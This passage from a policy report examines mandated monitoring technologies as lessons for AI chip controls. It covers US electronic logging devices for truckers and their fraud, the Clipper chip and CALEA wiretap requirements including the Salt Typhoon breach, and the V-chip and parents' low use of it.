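The United States has limited interstate truckers' hours since 1937, and Levinson, in *'Data Driven' Review*, says that truckers, employers and customers have been evading the limits ever since. Congress required electronic logs in 2012. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) published its final rule, *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, in the Federal Register in 2015. The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, although trucks with an older type of recorder had two more years to comply. An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records driving time automatically, but the driver still has to enter other work and rest, as in Europe.

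The drivers' main legal objection was privacy. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit struck down an earlier rule because FMCSA had not addressed the risk that employers would use the devices to harass drivers. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) challenged the 2015 rule, arguing among other things that constant electronic monitoring was an unconstitutional search. The same court rejected this argument in *OOIDA v. Department of Transportation* (2016), holding that even if the mandate did amount to a search, it was reasonable because trucking is a closely regulated industry in which drivers already had to keep records for inspectors. That reasoning would be less useful to a regulator in an industry without such a history.

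FMCSA relies on self-certification rather than a system like Europe's. FMCSA explains that it publishes detailed functional specifications, and that each provider gets a device onto the federal list by declaring in an online form that it has sufficiently tested every model and version. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that the agency has since said self-certification let providers register non-compliant devices and re-register devices it had already revoked.

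Enforcement has recently become much stricter. FMCSA revoked 38 devices in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026). In December 2025 it announced a new vetting process, in which staff verify a provider's contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device, then compare the application with those for current, inactive and revoked devices (CDLLife, 2025). By 20 May 2026, FMCSA had revoked 79 devices since the start of 2025, CDLLife reports. In July it revoked ten more, including one from a provider whose previous device had allowed a driver to operate for 47 hours before a fatal crash, according to Overdrive's *ELD registry cleanup*.

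The largest removal was on 12 November 2026, when 133 devices left the list. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that FMCSA revoked 121 and providers withdrew the other 12. The agency alleged that some providers erased driving time at a carrier's request, supplied false logs during roadside inspections, or produced logs in which trucks travelled at up to 130 mph. The rising numbers show that many unsuitable devices had been on an official list. They do not prove that fraud is increasing, since FMCSA is also looking harder for it.

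These allegations suggest that some American hauliers could buy help with cheating from the company that supplied their monitoring device. An ELD provider's customers are the carriers, so a provider that certifies its own product can attract dishonest ones by being lenient. A dishonest European haulier has to defeat a device that independent experts have tested, or find a workshop willing to help. Nobody has published comparable fraud rates for the two systems, so it is hard to say how much Europe's extra spending reduces cheating. But Europe's system at least makes it difficult for a manufacturer to sell a fraudulent design openly.

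Taking a device off the government's list may not remove the underlying problem. Wilkens (2026), in *The Hidden Problem Behind FMCSA's ELD Revocations*, describes research for a freight industry association which found that dozens of registered devices may run on the same software platforms. If so, the same fault or way of cheating can remain in devices sold under other brands. Revocation also hurts honest carriers that chose a listed device. They have 60 days to replace it, and FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) notes that after that, inspectors may order drivers still using it off the road.

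The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, now wants independent certification of electronic logging devices, better fraud detection and closer oversight of providers (Lockridge, 2026, *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification*). Canada already requires third-party certification (Wiseman, 2025, *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*). As of November 2026, American makers still certify their own devices.

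The United States also exempts trucks with engines made before 2000 from the ELD requirement, and the U.S. Department of Transportation recently affirmed the exemption. It should matter less each year as old trucks wear out, but in the meantime a carrier can avoid monitoring by keeping an old truck running.

### Effects on hours, speeding and crashes

The US government expected the ELD mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested whether it had made roads safer. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, they combined four million roadside inspections with all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their control group was eight of the largest carriers, which had installed ELDs years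 earlier, so the mandate should have changed little for them. They compared this group with smaller carriers, which were more likely to have waited until the deadline.

Compliance with the hours rules clearly improved. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the mandate. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, in MH&L News, reports that the most serious hours violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% once FMCSA enforced it strictly. The further drop suggests that enforcement mattered as well as installation. Even then, small carriers broke the hours rules more often than large ones.

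However, single-truck carriers also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott attributes this to drivers working faster to try to make up for productivity lost to the mandate. Many truckers are paid by the mile, and federal rules generally allow 11 hours of driving within 14 hours of starting work. A driver who lost two hours at a loading dock could once run past the limit and hide it in a paper log. With an ELD, driving faster is one of the few ways left to cover the same distance.

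The evidence for safer hours and more speeding is stronger than the evidence for more crashes. The study assumes that small and large carriers would have followed similar trends without the mandate. That is uncertain, because 2018 was a boom year for freight and small carriers may have had other reasons to hurry. Nine months is also a short time to detect a change in serious crashes, which are rare. But if the mandate had produced the large safety benefit officials promised, some sign of it should have appeared among the carriers it affected most.

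Cheating may still cause crashes. Fleets that inspectors have cited for ELD tampering have a 56% higher crash rate, according to a forthcoming safety alliance report mentioned in FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). Firms willing to falsify logs may also neglect their brakes, so we can't tell from this figure how many crashes the tampering caused.

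European tachographs have recorded speed as well as hours since 1970, when the Council argued that this would encourage sensible driving. EU law also requires speed limiters on heavy vehicles. A European driver who speeds to make up lost time is therefore more likely to leave a record, and the limiter restricts how fast the truck can go. American regulators also proposed limiters for heavy vehicles but withdrew the proposal, arguing that trucks forced to travel more slowly than the surrounding traffic were a hazard.

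## Wiretap capability in telephone networks: the Clipper chip and CALEA, from 1993

Unlike a tachograph, which truck drivers know is recording them, a wiretap is useful only if its target does not know about it. The police therefore need the telephone company's help, and the company needs equipment that can copy a call. In the early 1990s American officials feared that new technology would make wiretapping impossible. Their first response was the Clipper chip, a voluntary encryption device whose keys the government could obtain. It failed within about three years. The second was the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994. It requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps and is still in force.

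### Why officials expected to lose wiretaps

On older networks, a technician could tap a telephone by attaching wires to the copper pair between the suspect's home and the local exchange, because every call had to cross it. Digital exchanges offered services such as call forwarding, which could send a call elsewhere before it reached that pair, and mobile phones had no copper pair. According to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order that reviews CALEA's history, Congress wanted to preserve authorised surveillance despite "recent, rapid technological changes".

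Encryption was a separate problem, since even a perfect copy of an encrypted call is useless without the key. Few people encrypted their telephone calls in 1993, but officials expected the technology to improve and spread. They intended Clipper to solve this problem before it became serious.

### How Clipper's key escrow was meant to work

In the directive *Public Encryption Management* (1993), President Clinton told the Attorney General to ask makers of encrypted communications equipment to install a chip that government engineers had designed. Mykotronx, a California company, would program the chips and sell them to manufacturers. The first products would be small devices that attached to an ordinary telephone.

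Key escrow means leaving a copy of a key with a third party, who may release it only under set conditions. Each Clipper chip had a serial number, a unique key *U* and a family key *F* that all the chips shared. The two telephones also used a key *K* to encrypt their conversation. The chip sent out three things:

- the conversation, encrypted with *K*
- the key *K*, encrypted with *U*
- the serial number, encrypted with *F*

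When Mykotronx programmed a chip, it would split the unique key into two components, so that

*U* = *A* + *B*

using a kind of binary addition in which neither component alone reveals anything about the total. Separate custodians would hold *A* and *B*. Police with a court order would record the encrypted call and use *F* to recover the serial number. They would take that number and the order to both custodians, add the components to obtain *U*, use *U* to recover *K*, and finally use *K* to decrypt the conversation.

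Splitting the key protected users against one dishonest custodian, but not against a government that controlled both. The White House had promised "two independent entities". Its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both answered to the president, as did the FBI. Each device's unique key also stayed the same from call to call, so anyone who had obtained it for one investigation could use it on any other recorded call from that device. Limiting the police to the calls covered by a warrant therefore depended on procedure.

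### Why Clipper failed

The government hoped to spread the chip through its own purchases and its control of exports. It planned to buy several thousand devices with money from confiscated assets, and in 1994 it approved a voluntary federal standard that let agencies buy more. It also allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries while still restricting the most sophisticated encryption products. A manufacturer that wanted to sell one strong product at home and abroad therefore had some reason to choose Clipper. AT&T agreed to use the chip.

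Criminals could still buy other encryption products. The White House said in 1994 that Americans could use any encryption they liked and that it did not intend to change this. Clipper could still have caught careless criminals if it had become the default, but that required ordinary people to buy it, and they had little reason to. Because the encryption algorithm was secret, buyers had to take the word of the government and a panel of outside experts that it was sound. Secrecy also meant that the algorithm had to run in tamper-resistant hardware, just as encryption software was becoming cheap.

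Foreign buyers had even less reason to accept the chip. If a French company used Clipper telephones, two US government agencies would have held the keys, and the government openly wanted to preserve its ability to gather foreign intelligence. Permission to export helped manufacturers little if few foreigners wanted the product. Nvidia now cites Clipper as a warning against mandated controls in its own chips.

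In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, described a flaw in Clipper's escrow system. A user with some technical skill could keep the chip's strong encryption while making the escrowed key useless to the police. The flaw did not expose calls to eavesdroppers, but it undermined the government's only reason for preferring Clipper to other encryption. The chip was defunct by 1996. A mandate might have brought in buyers, but it would have required a ban on rival products, including software that anyone could copy, and it would have left the flaw in place.

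### What CALEA required

CALEA deals with access to calls and largely leaves encryption alone. Section 103 requires a telecommunications carrier to ensure that its equipment can do four things when the government has a court order or other lawful authority:

- isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them, normally as they happen
- isolate information that identifies calls, such as the numbers dialled, where it is reasonably available
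- deliver both in a form that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises
- do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and keeping the surveillance secret

This is a performance standard, and Congress reinforced it with an unusual rule that no law enforcement agency may use the Act to require "any specific design of equipment" or to prohibit a carrier or manufacturer from adopting any feature. The FBI could insist that a new exchange be able to deliver a suspect's calls, but it could not choose the software or block a service that was hard to tap.

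CALEA does not require a carrier to decrypt a customer's call unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. A carrier can therefore comply fully by giving the police a recording that nobody can understand. Congress required carriers to make wiretaps possible but did not solve the encryption problem that Clipper was meant to address.

Section 105 allows interception within a carrier's "switching premises" only with lawful authority and the intervention of one of the carrier's own employees. The government therefore cannot lawfully have a switch in its own office that turns on surveillance throughout the network. Thirty years later, this provision became the centre of a dispute over how much security the Act requires.

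### How the duty reached manufacturers

Congress put the main duty on carriers, which mostly buy their equipment rather than make it. A carrier that bought an exchange without the required functions would have to pay for changes later or risk a court order and daily fines, so it had good reason to demand those functions in its purchase contracts. Carriers' duties to locate emergency calls later affected phone makers in a similar way.

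Section 106 added a legal duty to this commercial pressure by requiring manufacturers to supply the features that carriers need "on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge". This mattered most to small carriers, which bought too little to put much pressure on a large supplier. It also made it harder for manufacturers to overcharge carriers that already used their exchanges, since a carrier could not cheaply replace an exchange to avoid overpriced wiretap software.

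A few companies made most of the exchanges in American telephone networks, and once a manufacturer had written intercept software for one model, it could supply every carrier that used that model. Carriers may also build their own system or use an outside company, according to Nextgov's *FCC leaders skirt call for wiretap security reform* (2024). Unlike the television tuner law, CALEA does not ban the import or sale of non-compliant equipment, and no official has to approve a design first. A manufacturer may sell an exchange without intercept functions for a private network, but it would struggle to sell one to a public telephone company.

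Under the Act, a court may order a carrier to comply only if the police have no reasonable alternative and the carrier could reasonably have complied with available technology. These conditions protected carriers from impossible demands, but they also made a quick penalty unlikely for a carrier that was merely slow.

### The industry standard and *USTA v. FCC*

Congress imposed a duty to make calls available but let industry bodies specify the signals and their format in published technical standards. Carriers and manufacturers that follow these standards have a safe harbour. The duty applies even if the industry publishes nothing. Anyone who thinks a standard is deficient, including the FBI or a privacy group, can ask the FCC to set a better one.

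The industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI complained that it omitted nine capabilities, which became known as the "punch list". Privacy groups objected that the standard gave the police too much, including the location of the antenna handling a mobile call. In 1999 the FCC kept the industry's provisions and added six of the FBI's nine items.

The United States Telecom Association, which represents carriers, challenged the FCC in the D.C. Circuit. In *USTA v. FCC* (2000) the court struck down four of the six additions because the FCC had not properly explained why the Act covered them or how it had weighed cost and privacy. One of the four concerned digits dialled after a call connects. These can be a telephone number entered after calling a long-distance service, which the police would want, or an account number entered after calling a bank. The court upheld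 the provisions on antenna location and on data sent in packets, such as internet traffic.

The FCC restored all four items in 2002 with a fuller explanation. Because of the ban on government designs, the FBI had to argue for its requirements in public and the FCC had to justify them. But the ban did not leave the details entirely to industry. A performance standard as broad as section 103 needed a detailed technical document before anyone could build to it, and the FBI could contest that document line by line.

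### The $500 million fund and the missed deadlines

Exchanges last for many years, so Congress treated existing equipment separately. It authorised $500 million over four years and allowed the government to pay carriers to modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995. If a carrier asked for payment and the Attorney General did not agree to cover all reasonable costs, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it.

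Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, but they could ask the FCC to rule that compliance was not reasonably achievable, given its cost and its effects on privacy, competition and telephone rates. If the FCC agreed and the government would not pay the extra cost, that equipment counted as compliant too. The government also had to estimate how many taps each area might need at once, and a carrier did not have to add that capacity until the government agreed to pay for it.

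An amendment allowed the fund to pay manufacturers directly. The FBI spent much of the money on licences for manufacturers' intercept software, which carriers could install without paying for its development. This was more efficient than reimbursing hundreds of carriers for the same work, and it gave manufacturers a customer for a feature that telephone subscribers did not want.

Even with public money, the industry missed the original deadline of 25 October 1998. J-STD-025 had appeared only ten months earlier, and manufacturers still had to write and test the software. The FCC moved the deadline for the basic standard to June 2000 and gave carriers longer for packet data and the punch list. Many carriers then obtained individual extensions, which the Act allows for up to two years at a time.

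Letting industry write the standard caused part of the delay, since manufacturers were reluctant to build features that the FCC or a court might soon change. The payment rules also contributed. A carrier with an old exchange could remain legally compliant while it waited for the government's money.

Digital switching did not end wiretapping, as officials had feared it would. American courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994 and 3,194 in 2010, according to the federal courts' annual reports. The totals rose partly because police investigated more cases involving mobile phones, and they don't show how many of the taps would have failed without CALEA.

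### Broadband and internet telephony

By the early 2000s people could make calls over the internet instead of the telephone network. CALEA excludes equipment for private networks and "information services", which include email and other electronic messaging. But it lets the FCC treat a service as a telecommunications carrier if the service replaces a substantial part of local telephone service and covering it would be in the public interest. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), the definitions of "information services" and "telecommunications carrier" caused the most dispute.

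In 2005 the FCC used the replacement provision to extend CALEA to broadband providers that own their network facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It gave them until May 2007 to comply. Universities feared that they would have to rebuild campus networks, and the American Council on Education, which represents them, sued.

The FCC had classified broadband as an information service under the main communications statute, so the universities argued that CALEA's exclusion of information services had to cover it. In *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006), the D.C. Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. The majority accepted that CALEA defines a carrier more broadly than the main statute does, and that broadband could have both a telecommunications part, which CALEA covers, and an information part, which it does not. Judge Harry Edwards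 dissented, arguing that Congress had exempted information services outright.

The decision gave universities some relief by confirming that private networks remained exempt. It also relied on *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court later abandoned, but the Court left earlier rulings based on the doctrine in place.

The FCC had closed a large gap in coverage without a new Act, but messaging services were still not covered. A suspect could switch from a covered telephone call to an encrypted messaging app in seconds. Telephone exchanges took years to replace, so a law written for them was always likely to lag behind software.

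### The security objection and the Athens case

Security researchers have long objected that a mandated access feature creates a weakness shared by every network that has it. An intercept function copies calls to an outsider without alerting the people on the line. If many carriers' equipment has the same function, an intruder who learns to misuse it on one network may be able to misuse it on others. The secrecy required for lawful surveillance can also hide unlawful surveillance, and anyone who obtains the list of active wiretaps can see whom the police are watching.

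An intrusion in Greece between August 2004 and March 2005 supports much of this objection. Unknown intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and used the exchanges' built-in intercept functions to copy the calls of about 100 people. The targets included the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, senior ministers and military officials. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, discovered the software while investigating undelivered text messages.

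CALEA did not apply in Greece, but many countries had similar requirements, and manufacturers included intercept functions in equipment they sold internationally. Vodafone Greece had received these functions in a software upgrade without buying the separate system for managing lawful wiretaps. Its network could therefore intercept calls but did not keep the records that might have exposed misuse. This is a problem for CNAS's proposal to put dormant controls in AI chips, because owners may not monitor a feature they do not use.

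An intercept function of the mandated type made the intruders' job easier, even if it did not let them in. They were skilled enough to install hidden software in a telephone exchange, and they might have managed to copy calls without an existing intercept function. But they would have had to write much more of the software themselves, with more chances of making a mistake that someone would notice.

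### What Salt Typhoon did to American intercept systems

In autumn 2024, news emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly reported that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American law enforcement.

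The public evidence does not establish that CALEA let the hackers in. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports a briefing in which a senior FBI official said that the hackers had reached the CALEA systems but had not necessarily used them as the first way in. At two companies, investigators found that the hackers had been exploring other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes a widespread belief that the attack had exploited the Act's access requirements.

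That evidence covers two victims out of around 80 providers in the United States and abroad, according to the same report. The official's wording leaves open whether attackers entered through an intercept system at another provider. But other evidence also points to ordinary weaknesses. The FCC has said that the attacks exploited publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable faults, and Nextgov reports that many of the systems lacked adequate logs of device activity.

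The hackers targeted and reached the intercept systems, but nobody has publicly established that they usually entered the networks that way. The objection does not depend on that. CALEA systems also handle some orders against suspected foreign agents, so a Chinese spy agency that could read them might learn which of its people the Americans had discovered. The official would not say exactly which of the foreign intelligence surveillance systems the hackers had accessed.

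### Whether lawful access can be secured

Defenders of lawful access reply that the problem is poor security around the feature. A carrier can isolate its intercept system, require strong proof of identity from employees and keep records that intruders cannot alter. CALEA already requires that a person approve each tap and that carriers protect other people's communications. Biden administration officials, quoted by The Record, said that Salt Typhoon's campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier" if companies had followed minimum practices such as prompt patching and multi-factor authentication.

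This reply is convincing about ordinary intruders but less reassuring about a foreign intelligence service that can spend years looking for one mistake, because the carrier must still keep a working intercept function in its network. It also depends on carriers following good practice, and the government has struggled to decide whether CALEA requires them to.

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords and controlling access according to an employee's role. Those measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder could enter through an office computer and then move to a well-protected exchange. The FCC also proposed rules that would have required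 a wide range of communications companies to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and EPIC opposed the request. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published a letter urging the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, not to roll back protections that followed one of the worst cyberattacks in history. Two days later, on 20 November 2025, the FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposed rules.

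The FCC argued that section 105 covers only the interception of communications in transit within a carrier's switching premises, and does not extend to every computer a carrier owns or the data stored there. It added that it could not enforce its reading of the Act without first making rules. It also called the January standard vague and inflexible, and pointed to carriers' voluntary promises to patch faster, review access controls and share information about threats.

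The narrower reading fits the words of section 105 better, but its result is odd. CALEA requires carriers to maintain a system for secretly copying calls but, as the FCC now reads it, does not require them to secure the rest of the network, through which an intruder might reach that system. Other federal and state rules apply to some carriers, but the improvements the FCC cited were voluntary, and it acknowledged that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities involved.

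The government has also had trouble protecting its own part of the wiretap system. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network that it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. According to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), the network held returns from pen registers, which record the numbers a telephone calls. Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the intruders exploited the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor, and that the breach may have threatened national security or exposed a large amount of personal information. No carrier's intercept equipment failed, but lawful access requires the police to store what carriers send them, and securing the carriers does not protect those stored records.

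*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, November 2026) revealed that CISA had received a report in June 2022 describing "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks and had withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require mandatory cybersecurity standards and prevent the hacks. Whether the standards would have prevented them depends on what they covered. One weakness in the report was SS7, an old signalling system that telephone networks use to exchange information about calls, but two former officials said that Salt Typhoon had not used it to gain access. Mandatory patching would have been more likely to help than fixing SS7.

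## The V-chip in television sets, from 1996

In 1996, two years after CALEA, Congress required television sets to include a V-chip, which blocks programmes according to their ratings. Congress left its use to parents, whereas the capability that CALEA required in telephone networks was for the police. Nearly every new American set has had a V-chip since January 2000, but surveys over the next two decades found that most parents never turned it on.

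### What Congress expected

Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 begins with nine findings, reprinted in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*. Congress found that children who watch violent programmes tend to become more aggressive later, and that parents "strongly support technology" that would let them block such programmes. It estimated that the average child sees 8,000 murders on television by the end of elementary school. The last finding calls giving parents this technology a "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored means" of protecting children, which is the language American courts use when deciding whether a law restricts speech too much. A device that parents controlled had a much better chance of passing that test than a ban on violent programmes.

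Polls suggested that parents would use the V-chip. The National Catholic Register's *Poll Says Most Parents Look To TV Ratings for Guidance* reports that 65% of the 1,358 parents in a 1998 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, said they would use one if they had it. An April 1999 poll cited in Reason's *When the Chips Are Off* put the figure at 77%. But the charts in the foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* (1998) show that only 29% thought they were likely to buy one. Supporters of a mandate could fairly argue that parents wanted the feature but would not go looking for it, though the gap could also mean that many parents did not want it very much.

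### From the rating to the blocked screen

The V-chip works in four steps:

1. The network or producer rates the programme. Age ratings run from TV-Y, for all children, through TV-PG and TV-14 to TV-MA, for mature audiences. Letters can be added for content, such as V for violence or L for coarse language.
2. The broadcaster sends the rating as data in a part of the signal that viewers do not see. In analogue television this was line 21, which already carried captions for deaf viewers.
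3. The set reads the rating and compares it with the limit that a parent has stored behind a password.
4. If the programme exceeds the limit, the set mutes the sound, blacks out the picture and removes the captions.

A parent can block programmes by age rating, content or both, and blocking one level can automatically block all stricter ones. Blocking by content alone is less reliable, because some programmes carry an age rating but no content letters. The FCC urged TV makers to display a warning about this but did not require one. News and sports carry no rating, and a new set lets unrated programmes through unless the owner changes the setting.

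The chip cannot recognise violence, so it relies on the ratings it receives. Congress gave the industry a year to create a voluntary rating system acceptable to the FCC, which would otherwise write guidelines itself, but did not order broadcasters to supply ratings. Broadcasters, cable companies and film studios created a system, and the FCC accepted it in March 1998. The FCC had also proposed to forbid stations and cable systems from deleting ratings, but dropped this because the industry had promised to transmit them. Set makers were therefore legally required to make televisions that could read ratings, although broadcasters had only promised to send them. Location verification for AI chips would similarly depend on somebody running the servers that send the timed challenges, since a chip cannot answer a challenge it never receives.

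### The manufacturing rule and its deadlines

Section 551 added two provisions to the Communications Act. The first, 47 U.S.C. 303(x), requires the FCC to mandate a blocking feature in television sets with screens of 13 inches or more, measured diagonally. The second, 330(c), bans shipping non-compliant sets between states or manufacturing them in the United States. The manufacturing ban closed a gap in the UHF tuner law, which had not covered sets made and sold within one state.

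The FCC first proposed that half of each maker's models have the blocking feature by July 1998 and the rest by July 1999. Makers replied that designing a new set took 18 to 24 months and that they could not start until the rules were final. *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (FCC, 1998) moved these deadlines to 1 July 1999 and 1 January 2000. The FCC's summary in the Federal Register (1998) adds that makers did not need to test the feature separately, because they could easily confirm compliance while designing the set. The FCC could still ask for documents.

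Makers argued about the dates but otherwise resisted little. Everyone who commented on the proposed technical standard supported it, and the makers' own trade association had written it. The FCC already required sets of this size to decode captions from line 21, so reading a rating from the same line was a modest addition. Complying also put no maker at a cost disadvantage to its rivals.

The FCC accepted most of the makers' other requests. Some groups wanted sets to work with several competing rating systems, including one based on medical research. Makers said this would raise costs and confuse parents, and the FCC required sets to support only the industry's ratings and the film studios' existing ones. It refused Philips's request to exempt sets for hotels, hospitals and bars, because the Act exempted only sets with small screens.

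The rule had three exclusions that became more important later. It did not cover tuner boards sold separately for computers, or a screen and tuner sold in separate transactions. It also did not cover computers that showed internet video, because that video did not carry ratings in a form the V-chip could read. Few families watched television that way in 1998.

### Surveys and a trial of actual use

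For the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001), interviewers telephoned a random national sample of 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17 in May and June 2001. They counted anyone who had bought a set since January 2000 as a V-chip owner. Among all parents, 40% owned one. Among those owners, 47% knew that they had it, and 36% of the owners who knew had programmed it. The share of all parents using the V-chip was therefore

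0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 0.07

or 7%. Replacing old sets would in time raise the first number towards one. But even if every parent had owned a V-chip, the other two numbers would have held use to 17%.

Ownership rose, but use stayed low. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Media and Public Policy* (2004) surveyed 1,001 parents that July and August. It found that 15% had used the V-chip, while 39% had bought a set since January 2000 but did not think it had one. Nearly 20 years after Congress passed the Act, Vaala, Bleakley and colleagues surveyed 1,431 parents and found that 81% knew about the ratings, but only 16% of those parents, or 13% of the whole sample, had ever used the V-chip.

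For *Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (2003), Jordan and Woodard observed families rather than relying, as surveys do, on what parents remember and are willing to admit. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center recruited 150 Philadelphia families with children aged 7 to 10 and randomly assigned them to three groups. They gave 58 families a V-chip set and taught the mothers to program it, and gave 52 families the same set with only a general demonstration. The remaining 40 received money but no set. The researchers hid the purpose of the study, and only 11% of parents guessed it.

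After a year, 77 of the 110 families with new sets had never used the V-chip. Another 24 had tried it but did not have it on when the researchers last visited, and nine were still using it. Five control families bought a V-chip set themselves, and none of them used the feature. The trial was small and limited to Philadelphia, but it suggests that surveys asking whether parents have *ever* used a V-chip overstate regular use, since 30% of the families with new sets had programmed it at some point and only 8% were using it at the end.

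### Why parents left it off

Many parents did not know they had the feature. In the Philadelphia trial, 35% of those who received a set said it could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could. More of the families given training tried the V-chip, 36% against 23% of the others. Jordan and Woodard call this difference significant, but it amounts to 21 families against 12 and could easily have arisen by chance. Only six trained families and three untrained ones were still using the V-chip after a year, so ignorance cannot fully explain the low use.

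The controls were also awkward. Parents had to work through at least five menus, some of which disappeared if the parents were slow. They then had to lock their choices with a password, and several missed this step without realising that their settings had no effect. Only 27% of mothers felt able to block violent TV-MA programmes. In 1998 the FCC had wanted blocking to be "user friendly" but declined to regulate security features or much of the interface, because it expected makers to compete to please buyers. Such competition works poorly for a feature that most buyers do not know they are getting.

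Even a well-designed V-chip blocks nothing until somebody turns it on. The Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* describes its use as "entirely optional". A tachograph, by contrast, records whenever the truck moves. A set that blocked programmes by default would have protected more children, but it would have annoyed adults without children and weakened the legal argument that parents were making the choice.

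The ratings gave parents another reason not to use the V-chip. In Kaiser's 2001 survey, 40% of parents who had used the ratings thought that most programmes were rated inaccurately, and just 5% of parents understood the letter D, for suggestive dialogue. *Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016), a study in Pediatrics, timed four kinds of behaviour in 323 episodes of 17 shows. According to Crux's *Study cites content creep in making TV ratings unreliable* (2019), it found that ratings did not distinguish between shows on three of the four behaviours, and that violence was common even in shows rated for seven-year-olds. The test was a little harsh, because the industry has no label for two of the behaviours, drinking and smoking. The finding on violence is more damaging, because violence was the main reason for the V-chip.

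By the 2017–18 season, a parent who blocked TV-14 shows would also have lost far more of the prime-time schedule than a decade earlier. Crux reports that between the 2007–08 and 2017–18 seasons, the number of prime-time shows rated TV-14 rose from 273 to 383, while the number rated TV-PG fell from 346 to 224.

Old sets limited the V-chip's effect even in homes that used it. Families in a follow-up to the Philadelphia trial had four televisions on average, and mothers pointed out that a determined child could watch a blocked programme on another set. This problem faded as families replaced their sets, but by then children were watching on other devices. A survey of parents by NCTA, the cable industry's association, found that children were increasingly streaming television on various devices. Phones and most tablets are below the 13-inch threshold, and a streaming service on a large set relies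 on its own parental controls.

Cable and satellite boxes had offered their own parental controls for years. In *TV Watch*, Meyer describes a poll in which 17% of parents used cable controls, 12% used satellite controls and 5% used the V-chip. Media companies founded the group behind the poll to oppose new regulation, so the group had reason to show that parents were coping. Still, some parents who did not use the V-chip were clearly blocking programmes in other ways.

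### The case for a feature that few people use

A low rate of use does not necessarily mean that the V-chip failed, since a safety feature can be worth having even in homes that never use it. Among the Philadelphia families who never tried it, 32% said they did not need it and another 23% trusted their children to choose sensibly. Parents who wanted it seem to have liked it. In the follow-up, researchers programmed the V-chip for 28 families, who agreed to leave it on for a month. Mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and 23 said they were likely to keep using it. In Kaiser's 2004 survey, 61% of parents who had used the V-chip called it very useful.

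This is a good defence if the aim was to give parents a choice. It is weaker if the aim was to reduce the violence children see, which takes up much of Congress's findings. Most families in the follow-up blocked only TV-14 or TV-MA programmes, and their children's viewing hardly changed. Families who already supervise their children may lose least by leaving the V-chip off, but children with inattentive parents get no protection from it. The mothers' plans to keep using it are also weak evidence, since 65% of parents said in 1998 that they would use one.

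The ratings were more popular than the chip. By 2001, 56% of parents had used them to decide what their children could watch. Congress might have achieved much of this benefit by persuading broadcasters to show ratings on screen, without requiring new hardware in television sets.

### The FCC's assessments up to 2026

In April 2007 the FCC told Congress that the V-chip and ratings were not protecting children effectively from violence. It also said that Congress could regulate violent programmes without breaching the First Amendment, according to CBS News' *Parents Wary Of Media Content, Study Says*. In 2008 Congress instead passed the Child Safe Viewing Act, which required the FCC to study newer blocking technologies. The FCC reported in 2009 that no single technology worked across all media.

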